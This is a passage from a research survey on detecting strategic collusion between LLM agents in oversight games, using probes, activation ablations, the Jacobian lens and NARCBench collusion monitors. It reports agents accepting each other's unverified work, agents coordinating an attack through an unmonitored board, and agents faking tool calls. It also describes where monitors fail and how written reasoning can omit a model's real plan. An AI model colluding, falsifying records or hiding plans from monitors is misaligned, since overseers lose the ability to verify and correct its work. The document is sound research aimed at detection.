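The results of these tests fit a belief held in memory better than a pact. The evidence is strongest for GPT-6-Luna, which changed its behavior when the audit explained the rule. Even for this model, losing the chat would end a pact as well as a belief. Any such pact can't have been an explicit agreement, though, because the model's pairs made none. DeepSeek's rates are so close to 100% that partial effects of almost any restriction could go undetected.

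### When a restriction changes the task

The main objection to all these tests is that a restriction may also change the task or make it harder. An agent without its memory loses what it knew about its partner, but it also loses its experience with the task and reads a much shorter prompt. Any of these could explain a change in its behavior.

An experiment that removes information needs a matched control, which changes the task in the same way but leaves that information intact. For memory, the experimenter could delete the past chat in one group and an equal amount of old tool output in another. Suppose that collusion falls from 80% to 20% without the chat, but only to 65% without the tool output. About 15 of the 60 percentage points would then come from having a shorter record, and the other 45 would depend on the chat. Cahyono's partial removals have no such control, so the differences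 between the models could partly reflect how each handles a record with gaps.

Experiments on messages between agents also need to control for thinking time. An agent that changes its answer after reading a peer's message may have done so only because it had a second chance to think. *Who Convinced Whom?* therefore compares debate with independent reflection, in which the agent gets a matched opportunity to reconsider without hearing from anyone. In an oversight game, the experimenter should also check how well the agents do their own tasks under each restriction. If the restricted agents solve fewer tasks than the control group, the restriction has made the work harder, and a change in their verdicts may be due to that difficulty rather than to what they know of each other.

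## Probing and ablating the internal model of the other agent

Removing a message or a memory changes the agent's prompt, which can also change the task. An experimenter who has the model's weights can keep the prompt the same and remove what the model has inferred about its partner. These inferences appear in the model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. If removing an estimate of the partner's behavior ends the collusion, and the agent can still do its own work, that is strong evidence of strategic collusion. The closest experiments so far use repeated matrix games and benchmarks that prompt agents to collude.

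### What counts as a model of the other agent

Suppose Alice and Bob are debating. Something in Alice's activations counts as a model of Bob if it carries information about his policy or next move beyond what is in her own task state, and if she uses it to choose what to do. Her task state is what she needs for her own work, such as the question, her answer and the record of the debate so far.

The condition about the task state is easy to overlook. Suppose Bob attacks whenever Alice's argument is weak. Her activations may well represent how weak her argument is, so an experimenter could predict Bob's attack from them even if they represent nothing about Bob.

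The usual reading tool is a probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations. If $h$ is the list of activations at one layer, a linear probe estimates the probability that Bob will attack as

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w^\top h + c)}}.$$

Training adjusts $w$ and $c$ while the model's weights stay fixed. The vector $w$ is a direction in activation space, and the further $h$ lies along it, the more likely an attack is. The experimenter then tests the probe on debates it was not trained on.

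Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, trained such probes on three open-weight models, including Llama 3.1 70B. In one of their games, the model repeatedly chose between two actions against an opponent with a fixed strategy. Using the activations just before the model chose, the probes recovered the opponent's strategy more accurately than the model did when asked.

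Activations can't contain information that isn't already in the prompt or the weights, so a probe can succeed even if the model hasn't worked anything out about its opponent. To check for this, Sobotka and colleagues trained the same kind of linear predictor directly on the game information in the prompt. It predicted the opponent's strategy almost as well as the probe did, because that strategy is close to a simple count of past moves. It stayed near chance on the opponent's type, which requires more inference. Only the probe's result for type is therefore good evidence that the models had computed something about the opponent.

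Psychologists use the false-belief task to separate a person's own knowledge from their model of someone else. The participant has to predict what a character with a mistaken belief will do. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) applied this idea to language models. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), linear probes on two small models could distinguish the character's belief from the model's own information as the reader of the story. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) found a similar separation in models that also process images and video.

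An oversight game could include the same kind of conflict. Alice might know that part of a log is missing while Bob believes it is complete. A probe for Bob's belief should then have a different output from a probe for Alice's. The experimenter should also reword the prompts, because the survey reports that a model's representations of another's belief shift with changes in wording that shouldn't matter, while those of its own belief stay fairly stable.

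### Finding a belief and showing that the model uses it

A language model learns by predicting text, including the words of other speakers, so Alice's activations very likely contain some information about Bob's likely reply. A probe can find this information even if the information doesn't affect what Alice does. To show that Alice uses it, the experimenter has to change the activations that encode it while the model is running and see whether Alice's action changes.

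A probe can detect a belief that has little effect on what the model does. When Sobotka and colleagues pushed the activations towards a particular belief, the models' actions changed only slightly. They also calculated that acting optimally on the beliefs their probes detected would have raised the payoff in about 95% of games. In those games, anyone relying on a probe alone would have judged the models more strategic than they were.

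Good play doesn't show that a model has an accurate internal model of the other agent. In a small test of six matches, *Beyond Successful Play* (2026) found that a constant guess was more accurate than four models' estimates of an opponent's behavior. The test used the models' outputs, so their activations might have contained more accurate estimates.

A case study in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) comes closer to showing that a model uses its estimate of the other agent. The model faced an opponent that always cooperated, and the researchers repeatedly asked the model, as it reasoned, what it thought of the opponent. Its estimate improved after it wrote a sentence summing up the opponent's record, and deleting that sentence changed its later estimates. Once the model was confident, it settled on defecting after as few as five more pieces of reasoning.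 The deletion shows that the sentence affected the estimate. The order of events makes it plausible that the estimate affected the action, but this is a single game.

In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) intervened directly on model activations. Pairs of small language models played ten rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma and could send each other a sentence before each round. Qwen 2.5 7B changed its action from one round to the next 85% of the time without messages, compared with 13% with them.

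The researchers looked for a component of the activations that carried the content of the messages. They averaged the activations after messages about mutual benefit, did the same for messages about self-interest, and took the difference as a direction $d$ of length 1. They balanced the two sets by the partner's last action, so that $d$ wouldn't simply record that action. Then they removed the component along $d$ each time the model chose an action:

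$$h' = h - (h^\top d)\,d.$$

At layer 22 of 28, this raised Qwen's switching rate from 6% to 70%. The model still strongly favored one action in each round, so it wasn't choosing at random, but the favored action kept changing.

The 70% rate is not far from the rate without messages, as expected if the removal had cancelled their effect. But general damage to layer 22 might also make Qwen revert to its usual alternation. Removing a random direction would have helped distinguish these explanations. Lorè and colleagues acknowledge that they used random directions as a control only when adding a component, not when removing one. They also point out that the two kinds of message favor different actions, so $d$ could represent Qwen's own plan rather than anything about its partner.

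### Probes trained on instructed colluders

Most work on collusion and activations addresses a different question, whether a monitor can detect the colluders. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this called NARCBench. In its Core part, a committee of four agents votes between two options. In half the runs, two of the agents have instructions to push the worse option without revealing that they are working together, and a private channel to plan in. In the control runs, all four have honest instructions.

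The researchers trained a linear probe to separate colluders from honest agents, and used its direction to give each agent a deception score. Three of their five detection methods use only these scores. One takes the highest score, another takes the gap between the top two and the bottom two, and the third applies a small classifier to their spread. The fourth method trains a classifier on the full activations of all four agents, and the fifth measures how similar the agents' activations are to one another.

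They then applied the detectors without retraining to two further parts. Transfer contains six other kinds of work, such as code review and news writing, in which two agents are again told to collude. Stego is a card game in which two players secretly pass information through ordinary table talk. The scores below are AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen collusive run scores higher than a randomly chosen control run. Random guessing would score 0.5. Each cell gives the lowest and highest scores among the five methods.

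| Model | Core | Transfer | Stego |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 1.00 | 0.48–0.88 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.97–1.00 | 0.73–0.93 | 0.99–1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0.95–1.00 | 0.58–0.86 | 0.76–1.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.91–1.00 | 0.56–0.72 | 0.40–0.99 |

The Stego results are impressive because the transcripts contain so few signs of collusion. When Rose and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 examples from the committee task, which the probes also learned from, it flagged 11 of the 20 collusive card games and none of the honest ones. But the best method differed between models and tasks, so an operator who had to choose one in advance would do worse than the upper ends of the ranges. A method with a good AUROC can also miss most collusive runs when few false alarms are allowed. On Transfer, with Llama, the best method caught only 38% of collusive runs at one false alarm per hundred honest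 runs.

### Collusion that nobody ordered

Rose and colleagues also tested the detectors in settings where the prompt doesn't ask for collusion. They ran the peer-verification game 48 times with Qwen3-32B, with ten episodes per run. At least one agent colluded in 229 of the 480 episodes, but the agents put the collusion into words in only two of those. In a second test, the researchers recreated part of a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents coordinated an attack through an unmonitored message board. In the recreation, an agent could read another agent's request for help and then post a solution to a shared board.

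| Detection method | Peer-verification game | Message board |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier on full activations | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Similarity between agents | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Gap between high and low deception scores | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| Spread of deception scores | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Highest deception score | 0.49 | 0.55 |

The message-board column is close to uninterpretable. Only four agents in 1,152 runs posted a solution, so moving one of them from the top of the ranking to the bottom would change the AUROC by about 0.25. The researchers also applied a probe trained on Qwen3-32B to GPT-OSS-120B by dropping the extra entries from the probe's direction vector, although the same position in the two models' activations need not represent the same feature. They call these tests exploratory.

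The peer-verification column is more informative. All three methods that rely on the deception score alone perform at chance, so the direction that separated colluders from honest agents on the committees doesn't separate them here. The two methods that use the full activations do somewhat better, but they may be picking up something other than collusion. Rose and colleagues took these readings while the agents wrote their reflections, after each had read feedback that depends on its verdict. Collusion also tends to come later in this game, when the agents' memories are longer. Comparing only episodes with the same episode number and feedback would show whether any signal remains.

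The label is also looser than the collusion rate, because it includes episodes in which only one agent accepts without the log.

### A probe may be reading the order

The failure of the deception score fits the main objection to these benchmarks, which is that a probe could reach a perfect score by detecting that an agent has secret instructions. In NARCBench, only the colluders' system prompt contains instructions to collude, and anything the model computes after reading them can depend on them.

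Rose and colleagues varied the names, motives and wording, and kept the order to collude out of the final user prompt, which is identical for all four agents. These steps stop the probe from relying on a particular phrase, but it could still detect the order itself, because the system prompt influences every later activation. The researchers also trained a control probe to separate two random halves of the honest agents, and it failed, as it should. Because both halves had honest instructions, this control can't show what a probe learns when one group has orders to collude.

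Some better controls would be fairly easy to run. The experimenter could secretly tell a single agent, with no partner, to push the worse option. If this agent scores as high as a colluder, the direction tracks secret orders or deception rather than collusion. Another control uses agents that received the order but didn't carry it out. Rose and colleagues discarded 14 of their 50 collusive committee runs because the two agents hadn't both voted as instructed or had shown no sign of coordinating. High scores in the runs without coordination would suggest that the probe was detecting the order.

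Another possible explanation for the probe's chance-level scores in the peer-verification game is that there was no deception to detect. If agents there come to believe that a summary is enough evidence, as Cahyono concludes, they aren't deceiving anyone. We therefore can't tell from these scores whether the probe is too narrow or the agents are not colluding strategically.

Even a probe that passed all these controls would show only that an agent is a colluder, not that the agent represents how its partner will act, which strategic collusion requires.

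### Words that the model doesn't write

Molinari and Bettineschi (2026), in *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space*, used NARCBench to look at what colluders represent. Their tool is the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced earlier in 2026. A language model's final layer turns its activations into a score for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary, and the lens extends this to earlier layers. It measures how a small change in the activations at layer $\ell$ would change the final ones, averaged over many prompts:

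$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}(t')}{\partial h_\ell(t)}\right],$$

where $t$ is a position in the text and $t'$ is the same position or a later one. Multiplying a layer's activations by $J_\ell$ and then scoring the vocabulary as usual gives a list of words that the model is disposed to produce, even if it never does.

The researchers applied the lens to DeepSeek-V4-Flash just before each agent's reply. In 86 of 100 colluders, the ten highest-scoring words in at least one of the middle layers included a word for misrepresentation, concealment or remorse. When they gave the same agents the same user prompt with honest instructions, the figure was 33 of 100. Words for remorse separated colluders from their honest counterparts most clearly, appearing in 51 colluders and 3 honest counterparts. In 35 of 50 collusive runs, the two colluders shared one of these kinds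 of word that appeared in neither honest counterpart.

The gap is hard to interpret, partly because Molinari and Bettineschi chose their word lists from words that were unusually common in the colluders' own readings, so some of the difference was built in. Choosing the words on half of the scenarios and counting them on the other half would fix this. The prompt is again the more basic problem, because a model that has just read an order to mislead a committee may well have words for misleading in its activations.

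Their intervention avoids part of this problem because every condition has the same instructions. In the card game, one player has to work out from the other's remarks whether a hidden count is negative, neutral or high ("hot"). Molinari and Bettineschi swapped the components for "Negative" and "HOT" in the receiving player's activations, at every position except the one that produces the answer. The player then read 57% of the negative hands as hot, compared with 2% without the swap and at most 2% when they swapped the components for random pairs of words.

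The 57% figure comes from an exchange amplified by a quarter; an exact exchange gave 30%. The effect also went only one way. If the player's reading followed the two components, hot hands should have become negative, but none of the 42 did, and the share read as hot rose from 81% to 90%. The intervention seems to have pushed the player towards "hot" more than it swapped the two concepts. The random pairs are a weaker control than they look, because exchanging two words that both have small components barely changes the activations.

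Still, the experiment shows that the player uses the information it has decoded, which no probe could show. But that information is a fact about the cards, not a prediction of how its partner will behave. The experiment also measured the count the player would write in a private note, not the bet it would place.

### A detector that needs equal roles

Molinari and Bettineschi also built a detector, J-PACT, that needs no examples of collusion. It looks for concepts that two agents share more with each other than with the rest of the group. If $g_{ij,c}$ measures how strongly agents $i$ and $j$ share concept $c$, and there are $N$ agents, the pair's score for that concept is

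$$\max\left(0,\; g_{ij,c} - \frac{1}{2(N-2)}\sum_{k \neq i,j}\big(g_{ik,c} + g_{jk,c}\big)\right).$$

Averaged over four models, J-PACT reached an AUROC of 0.92 on Core and 0.99 on Stego, not far behind the trained probes. On Transfer it fell to 0.52, about chance, while the probes reached 0.73. The agents in Transfer have different roles, so two honest agents can share concepts because their jobs overlap. J-PACT also had only one observation of each agent in Transfer. Having a single observation explains some of the drop, but J-PACT still scored 0.78 on Core with one observation per agent.

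This is a serious limitation for oversight games, where agents have different roles by design, such as prover and verifier or solver and critic. With only two agents, there are no outsiders to compare with, and the formula would divide by zero. Agents from other matches could stand in as outsiders, but they would need the same roles and similar questions.

### An ablation for a debater

To test whether an agent models its partner, the experimenter needs a direction in the agent's activations that represents the partner's policy. For example, two debaters, Alice and Bob, might remember earlier debates and have stopped pointing out each other's errors. Their reward includes a penalty that lets both gain by cooperating, so a pact is possible. If Alice is colluding strategically, she doesn't point out Bob's errors because she expects him to retaliate if she does.

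1. Write two sets of histories for Alice. In one, Bob's harsh attacks follow her criticisms. In the other, he attacks equally often but at random times. Use the same questions and rewards in both sets.
2. Record Alice's activations just before she writes. Subtract the average for the random attacks from the average for the retaliation, and scale the result to length 1. This is the direction $d$.
3. Check on new questions that $d$ separates the two sets, and that it does so better than a linear predictor that sees only the visible record.
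4. Let Alice debate with the component along $d$ held at its average, and count how often she still ignores Bob's errors.
5. Repeat this with a random direction in place of $d$.
6. Test Alice alone on similar questions, and check that she can still find errors in a stranger's answer.

In step 4, setting the component to zero could push the activations outside their normal range. If $\mu$ is the average activation, this formula avoids that:

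$$h' = h - \big((h-\mu)^\top d\big)\,d.$$

The random control has to be of equal size. Qwen3-32B has 5,120 numbers in each layer's activations, so a random direction carries on average only 1/5,120 of their squared length. Removing it would do almost nothing, and $d$ would look special by comparison. The control should therefore move the activations just as far along a random direction $r$ of length 1:

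$$h'' = h - \big((h-\mu)^\top d\big)\,r.$$

A second control could be a direction computed in the same way as $d$, but with the labels of the histories shuffled. This direction is more likely to lie where the activations normally vary.

In a hypothetical experiment, Alice ignores Bob's errors in 80% of debates. Ablating the partner direction lowers this to 30%, while ablating a random direction lowers it only to 75%. Her accuracy on her own questions stays at 85%. About 45 points of the 50-point drop would then depend on what Alice represents about Bob. If her accuracy had fallen to 60%, the experimenter couldn't tell whether the ablation had removed her model of Bob or damaged her abilities in general.

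Removing one direction may not erase the model's estimate of Bob, because the model may store it in several places or work it out again in a later layer. Molinari and Bettineschi cite earlier work in which removing a single direction stopped a model from refusing requests. The experimenter should train a new probe on the altered activations and keep removing directions until the probe fails, with a matching random removal as a control each time.

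Alice's first reply to a saved history is also worth measuring separately, because it shows the ablation's direct effect. Once she criticises Bob, he responds differently, and everything after that reflects both the ablation and his response. The rest of the debate shows whether the pattern persists.

### The same test for a prover

For a prover, the partner's policy could be which part of a proof the verifier checks. The experimenter would train one prover with two verifiers, one that checks only the early steps and one that checks only the late ones, and show the prover some of the current verifier's earlier verdicts before each proof. A prover that models its verifier will put its gaps in the steps that verifier doesn't check. After the experimenter ablates that model, the location of the gaps should no longer depend on the verifier, but the prover should still solve problems as well as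 before.

The design needs two verifiers because a probe can only find something that varies. A prover trained with only one verifier may have learned to leave gaps in the late steps without representing anything about the verifier that checks them. Its activations would then contain no direction representing the verifier to remove, and the gaps would be an optimization artifact.

### What each cause predicts

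Agents also receive feedback about their own past choices, so the experimenter should look for a direction that tracks this feedback and remove it in a separate run. The causes then predict different results:

| Cause | Probe for the partner's policy | Partner direction removed | Feedback direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimization artifact | May succeed, but the agent doesn't use the information | No change | No change |
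| Strategic collusion | Succeeds, and better than the visible record | Pattern weakens and task skill remains | Little change, unless the agent infers the partner's policy from its own rewards |
| In-context adaptation | May succeed | Little change | Pattern weakens |

In the peer-verification game, the prediction for strategic collusion holds only if the reward deducts points for accepting without the log. Under the standard reward, a strategic agent that lost its model of the partner could keep accepting because doing so earns points.

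A pattern that survives the ablation is weaker evidence than one that ends. The direction may have missed nonlinear information, or the model may be poor at turning beliefs into actions, as the models of Sobotka and colleagues were. As a positive control, the experimenter could tell Alice to adapt to Bob, confirm that her replies differ between the two kinds of history, and then remove the direction. If this behavior also survives, the ablation is too weak to support any conclusion about the debate.

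### Agents that never see the opponent's moves

A cruder ablation works without access to activations. The experimenter trains a new agent with the same reward and amount of training, but with the opponent's past moves removed from its input, and checks whether it reaches the same degenerate equilibrium. In a pricing example from Eschenbaum and colleagues, sellers that saw only their own previous price could still reach high profits.

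In an oversight game, the new agent might be a prover with no record of the verifier's verdicts. If provers without the record stop giving useful proofs as often as provers with it, the pattern doesn't require a response to the verifier's past behavior. If only provers with the record stop, the verdicts matter, but the provers could still be reacting by simple reflex. LOLA's tit-for-tat players, for example, respond to the opponent's last move without predicting the next one. The experimenter would need the activation test to distinguish such a reflex from opponent modelling.

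Alice's other inputs can reveal Bob's moves even after they are removed. Suppose that in the peer-verification game she learns that her verdict was right and that the shared total was 20 points. Bob's verdict must then also have been right, and if she is confident in her own work, she can infer that he accepted it. To prevent this, the experimenter would have to show her only the points for her own verdict. In a debate, hiding Bob's speeches isn't enough, because her earlier rebuttals may quote him.

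Hiding the moves from a trained agent is quicker than retraining, but it gives the agent an input it has never seen, and any change in its behavior may come from that. Retraining without the moves avoids this problem but gives a less direct answer, because the new agent may learn the same pattern in a different way from the original.

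## What agents write about each other in their reasoning

Language models often write out their reasoning before they act, and an experimenter can read it without access to the model's weights. If two agents collude strategically, each has to consider what the other will do and may write some of this down. An agent that has only learned from its own rewards has no need to mention its partner's plans. But the reasoning is easy to misread, because many statements that sound like collusion aren't about the partner.

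The timing and audience of a statement also matter. In the peer-verification game, each agent writes a private reflection after every episode, so a reflection can influence the next verdict. The reason that accompanies a verdict may only justify a choice the agent has already made. A chat message is meant for the partner and may be an attempt to influence it.

### Four kinds of statement

The examples below come from agents that Luo and colleagues and Cahyono quote.

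| Subject | Example | Supports |
|---|---|---|
| The task | "The reported tests passed" | No particular cause |
| Past reward | "rejecting without complete evidence was marked wrong" | In-context adaptation |
| The partner's likely behavior | "simply accept her task if she accepts mine" | Strategic collusion |
| A joint plan | "let's agree to accept if our conclusions seem reasonable" | Strategic collusion |

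Statements about a partner are evidence of strategic collusion only if they concern the partner's likely behavior or a joint plan. "Bob is usually right" doesn't qualify because it describes Bob's work, and an agent that believes this has a reason to accept that work regardless of what Bob does in return.

The example about the partner's behavior comes from a model trained with PROVE, in the only collusive episode of the 100 in its main test. In it, the agent reasons fairly clearly about its partner, Alice. The agent had rejected for seven episodes, and all but one of those verdicts had been marked wrong in the feedback. It then considered accepting if Alice did the same. In its next verdict, it noted that she had "signaled acceptance of my task", and it accepted. One episode later, both agents rejected again.

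### Reflections that relax the rule

Most of the text from this game concerns the rule and past rewards. Luo and colleagues analysed the trajectories that Shi, Zhang and Yang published, using the original study's labels for reflections that relax the rule. Ninety-eight of 100 Qwen3.6 agents and all 100 Claude Opus 4.6 agents wrote such a reflection before they first accepted without the log.

The figure of 98 is less decisive than it sounds, because agents have several chances to write a relaxing reflection before they first accept. In Luo and colleagues' own runs of the base model, 78% of reflections relaxed the rule when the feedback had called a rejection wrong, and agents gave in after two such rejections on average. If the reflections were independent, at least one of two would relax the rule in

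$$1 - 0.22^2 \approx 95\%$$

of cases, even if reflections had no influence on verdicts. This is only a rough comparison, since Luo and colleagues identified relaxing reflections by keywords in their own runs.

The verdicts that follow each kind of reflection are more informative. When Qwen3.6 agents were still rejecting, their next verdict was an acceptance 63.8% of the time after a relaxing reflection and 11.4% of the time after any other. For Claude Opus 4.6, the rates were 97.2% and 0%.

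The feedback could still have caused both the reflection and the acceptance. The base model gave in 30% of the time after feedback had called one rejection wrong, and 83% of the time after it had called three wrong. Agents with more of this feedback may therefore be more likely both to write a relaxing reflection and to accept. Comparing only agents with the same feedback would reduce this problem.

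One base-model agent concluded that it should accept if Bob's answer matched its own findings, "rather than demanding the raw log which is impossible to transmit". The agent adopted a looser standard of evidence without predicting what Bob would do. In the version of the game where the log can't be sent, the base model also appealed to earlier episodes in 55% of its verdicts. Both findings are consistent with in-context adaptation.

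However, the game prompts agents to reflect on why the episode earned its reward, which encourages them to write about reward. To learn whether agents think about their partners, an experimenter should also try a neutral question, such as what the agent expects in the next episode.

### Agreements in the chat

Some pairs state a joint plan. Cahyono used the original study's judge to check whether each pair made an explicit agreement in the episode of its first mutual acceptance, and found one in 5 of 15 Gemini histories, 4 of 15 DeepSeek histories and none of the 15 GPT-6-Luna histories. Cahyono classes every history without a detected agreement as private relaxation, so that label doesn't confirm that an agent wrote a relaxing reflection.

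An agreement made to earn points should end when the points stop, and one that exists only in the chat should end when the agents lose the chat. In this experiment, the reward stopped without notice, and the experimenter removed the chat at the same moment. The table shows the share of later episodes in which both agents accepted.

| How collusion began | Histories | Reward stops silently | Reward stops with a notice | Chat removed |
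|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, explicit agreement | 5 | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| Gemini, no explicit agreement | 10 | 100% | 96% | 22% |
| DeepSeek, explicit agreement | 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek, no explicit agreement | 11 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-6-Luna, no explicit agreement | 15 | 78% | 56% | 0% |

The Gemini pairs with an explicit agreement were the ones that didn't need the chat, the reverse of what one might expect. Cahyono suggests that these agents had restated the agreement elsewhere in their memory, perhaps in their verdict reasons. Deleting both the chat and the reasons from those five histories would test this. With so few pairs, the gap could also reflect some other difference between the groups.

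The wording of the agreement suggests another explanation. The Gemini agent quoted in the first table proposed accepting if the conclusions seemed reasonable and the partial logs showed correct testing. This is a joint plan about what counts as evidence. Agents that adopted this standard could keep applying it without points and without remembering who had proposed it. An agreement to accept each other's work regardless of quality would be much better evidence of a pact.

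Cahyono also planted an appeal to reciprocity in an exploratory experiment with GPT-6-Luna. Bob told Alice that two of his tests had failed and added, "I accepted your last one; please accept mine." His answer was wrong, and colluding agents accepted it in only 2 of 27 cases. Agents without a history of collusion never accepted it. The appeal evidently couldn't outweigh the admission of failed tests, but the setup was demanding because rejecting wrong work also earned points. A follow-up experiment could isolate the appeal's effect by sending the same message with and without it, alongside work that looks sound.

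### What agents leave unsaid

When Cahyono told GPT-6-Luna colluders that a new agent had replaced their partner, they did not mention the replacement in any of their 146 verdict reasons or in any message they sent in the first episode after the notice. If these agents had relied on an understanding with their old partner, at least some of them would probably have commented on losing it.

The silence about the replacement is weak evidence on its own, because the reason given for a verdict is supposed to discuss the evidence for the partner's work. An agent could take the replacement into account and still write only about test results. Stronger evidence comes from the colluders' acceptance rate, which didn't change after the notice, as the section on changing the partner described.

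Agents also rarely wrote about coordinating in the Qwen3-32B runs of Rose and colleagues. Claude Sonnet 5, which judged the agents' reflections and the reasons they gave for their verdicts, found explicit mentions of coordination in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes.

The two studies counted different things, so this result doesn't necessarily conflict with the 98 of 100 agents that relaxed the rule in writing. An agent that writes "a summary is good enough" has relaxed the rule without saying anything about colluding. The 229 episodes also include those in which only one agent accepted, so some may have involved no coordination to describe. The two studies also used different models.

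The counts suggest that agents in this game write readily about the rule but rarely about a joint plan. This favors adaptation over strategy only if the agents would have mentioned a plan they had. Rose and colleagues leave open whether the agents colluded deliberately or just used poor judgment. To measure how often the judge misses a plan, an experimenter could add transcripts with known statements about coordination.

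### Sellers that write about price wars

The best evidence that agents act on what they write about a rival comes from a simulated market. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 periods. The agents couldn't send messages. Each saw the recent prices and its own sales and profits, and wrote "plans and insights" that it read in the next period.

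The researchers compared two prompts that both told the agent to maximise long-run profit. The profit prompt then repeated this goal, while the sales prompt pointed out that a lower price can increase sales. Prices ended above the competitive level with both prompts and were higher with the profit prompt.

The researchers then searched the plans for sentences about price wars and used a numerical measure of meaning to sort them into those about avoiding a price war and those about starting one. Most were about avoiding one, and these were more common with the profit prompt. A seller that avoids a price cut because its rival might retaliate is predicting the rival's response, so these sentences are the kind of evidence that supports strategic collusion.

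To test whether the sentences affected prices, Fish and colleagues used a method they call implantation. They rewound a finished run to an earlier point, replaced the agent's plans with text from other runs that expressed worries about price wars, and let the agent choose a price again. The price rose by 0.058 with the sales prompt and by 0.020 with the profit prompt. The smaller effect might mean that plans written under the profit prompt already expressed such worries. Implanting plans about undercutting lowered prices.

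Even the larger increase is at most about an eighth of the gap between the competitive price of 1.47 and the monopoly price of 1.93, though small effects could build up over many periods. Fish and colleagues also acknowledge that an implant changes several things at once. It removes the agent's old plans, which may include notes on prices that worked well. A fairer comparison would implant plans of the same length, with the same notes but no mention of a price war.

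An agent will charge more after reading an implanted worry of this kind, but that doesn't establish that its own worries caused its original price. To test that, the experimenter would have to delete the worries from the original plans and see whether the price falls.

A written fear of retaliation also doesn't show that the rival would retaliate. To study this, Fish and colleagues estimated how a seller's price depends on both sellers' previous prices:

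$$p_{i,t} = k_i + a\,p_{i,t-1} + b\,p_{j,t-1} + \text{error}.$$

A positive $b$ means that seller $i$ charges less after its rival $j$ has charged less. The sellers showed this pattern, and it was stronger with the profit prompt. But Tran and Yu's caveat applies here too. A positive $b$ is evidence of punishment only if it is larger than it would be for a seller that cares only about current profit.

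A later replication supports only part of this account. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the market with DeepSeek-V3.1. Prices exceeded the competitive level in 76% of runs with the profit prompt and 29% with the sales prompt. Of the 1,610 sentences related to price wars in the plans, 53.4% came from the profit prompt. The two prompts produced nearly the same amount of talk about price wars but clearly different prices, so counting such sentences is a poor measure of collusion. Garra repeated the descriptive text analysis but not the implantation.

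Garra also added a warning to the prompt. Agents then wrote less about price wars, but some still reasoned about keeping prices stable. Prices fell but stayed above the competitive level. An experimenter who searched only for the phrase "price war" would have overestimated the warning's effect.

### Reasoning that omits the cause or follows the decision

Written reasoning is faithful to the extent that it describes what produced the action. It can be unfaithful by leaving out a cause, or by giving reasons for a decision the model had already reached in some other way. Training can make reasoning less faithful. Rose and colleagues, citing 2025 work by Baker, Korbak and their colleagues, say that monitoring a model's chain of thought is fragile under optimisation pressure. For example, if training penalises a model for writing about a forbidden plan, the model may stop writing about it and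 still carry it out.

PROVE offers an example of text and action separating. Luo and colleagues followed agents after the feedback had called a rejection wrong:

| | Base model | After PROVE |
|---|---|---|
| The reflection relaxes the rule | 78% | 32% |
| Next verdict accepts, after a relaxing reflection | 72% | 9% |
| Next verdict accepts, after another reflection | 9% | 2% |
| Next verdict accepts, overall | 58% | 4% |

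If training had changed only how often agents wrote relaxing reflections, they would still have accepted in about 29% of cases ($0.32 \times 72\% + 0.68 \times 9\%$). If it had changed only what they did after each kind of reflection, the rate would have been about 7%. Most of the improvement therefore came from agents no longer acting on what they wrote. A monitor that judged the trained model by its reflections would expect far more unsupported acceptances than occur.

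The opposite error would be more dangerous. Because PROVE also trains the reflections, it could have taught agents to stop writing relaxing reflections but keep accepting. Agents accepted after only 2% of other reflections, which suggests that this didn't happen. After any training that includes reflections, experimenters should check this rate before they take a lack of relaxing reflections as a good sign.

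A justification written after the fact can still affect later decisions if it stays in the agent's memory, as the reasons for past verdicts did for GPT-6-Luna. Luo and colleagues describe reflections as the route into collusion, whereas Cahyono's memory tests suggest that reflections matter little once collusion has formed. Both may be right, because an agent could need a reflection to break the rule the first time and then rely on its earlier verdicts as precedents. Nobody has yet tested both stages in the same model.

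Some transcripts are unreliable because agents put false records in them. According to an investigation by the evaluation organisation METR, which Luo and colleagues cite, agents in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face faked tool calls in their own transcripts. Experimenters should check what agents write about their actions against a log that the agents can't edit.

### Editing a statement and sampling the action again

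An experimenter who doubts that an agent's written reasoning explains its action can change the reasoning and see whether the action changes. In an example from Cahyono, a GPT-6-Luna agent with its reflections deleted accepted Bob's work because his evidence and test results looked sound. When the reasons for its past verdicts were also deleted from the same history in the same episode, it insisted on the complete log and rejected the work. One pair of outputs could differ by chance, so the experimenter has to sample many verdicts from each version.

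In a hypothetical test, Alice's last reflection says that rejecting cost her points and that Bob will accept her work if she accepts his. The experimenter saves the episode just before her verdict, edits the reflection and samples 100 verdicts from each version:

| Version of the reflection | Alice accepts |
|---|---|
| Original | 80% |
| Sentence about past reward deleted | 35% |
| Sentence about Bob's response deleted | 77% |
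| Neutral sentence of equal length deleted | 79% |

Alice's verdict depends on the sentence about past reward. Deleting the prediction about Bob lowers her rate by three points, which is well within sampling error (the standard error is about six points). If the rates for the two deletions had been swapped, that would have been strong evidence that she conditions her verdict on Bob's response.

The test should use the reward that deducts points for accepting without the log, described in the section on payoffs. Under the standard reward, even a strategic Alice might accept without the prediction.

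As with partial memory removal, the experimenter has to delete any other copies of the statement, for example in Alice's chat messages. If she reasons again before her verdict, she may work out the same prediction and write it down. The experimenter should record how often this happens and analyse those samples separately.

Reversing a statement in Alice's memory instead of deleting it avoids leaving a gap. The experimenter could replace Alice's prediction about Bob with "Bob will decide without considering my verdict". The new sentence shouldn't contradict the rest of her memory, or she may disregard it.

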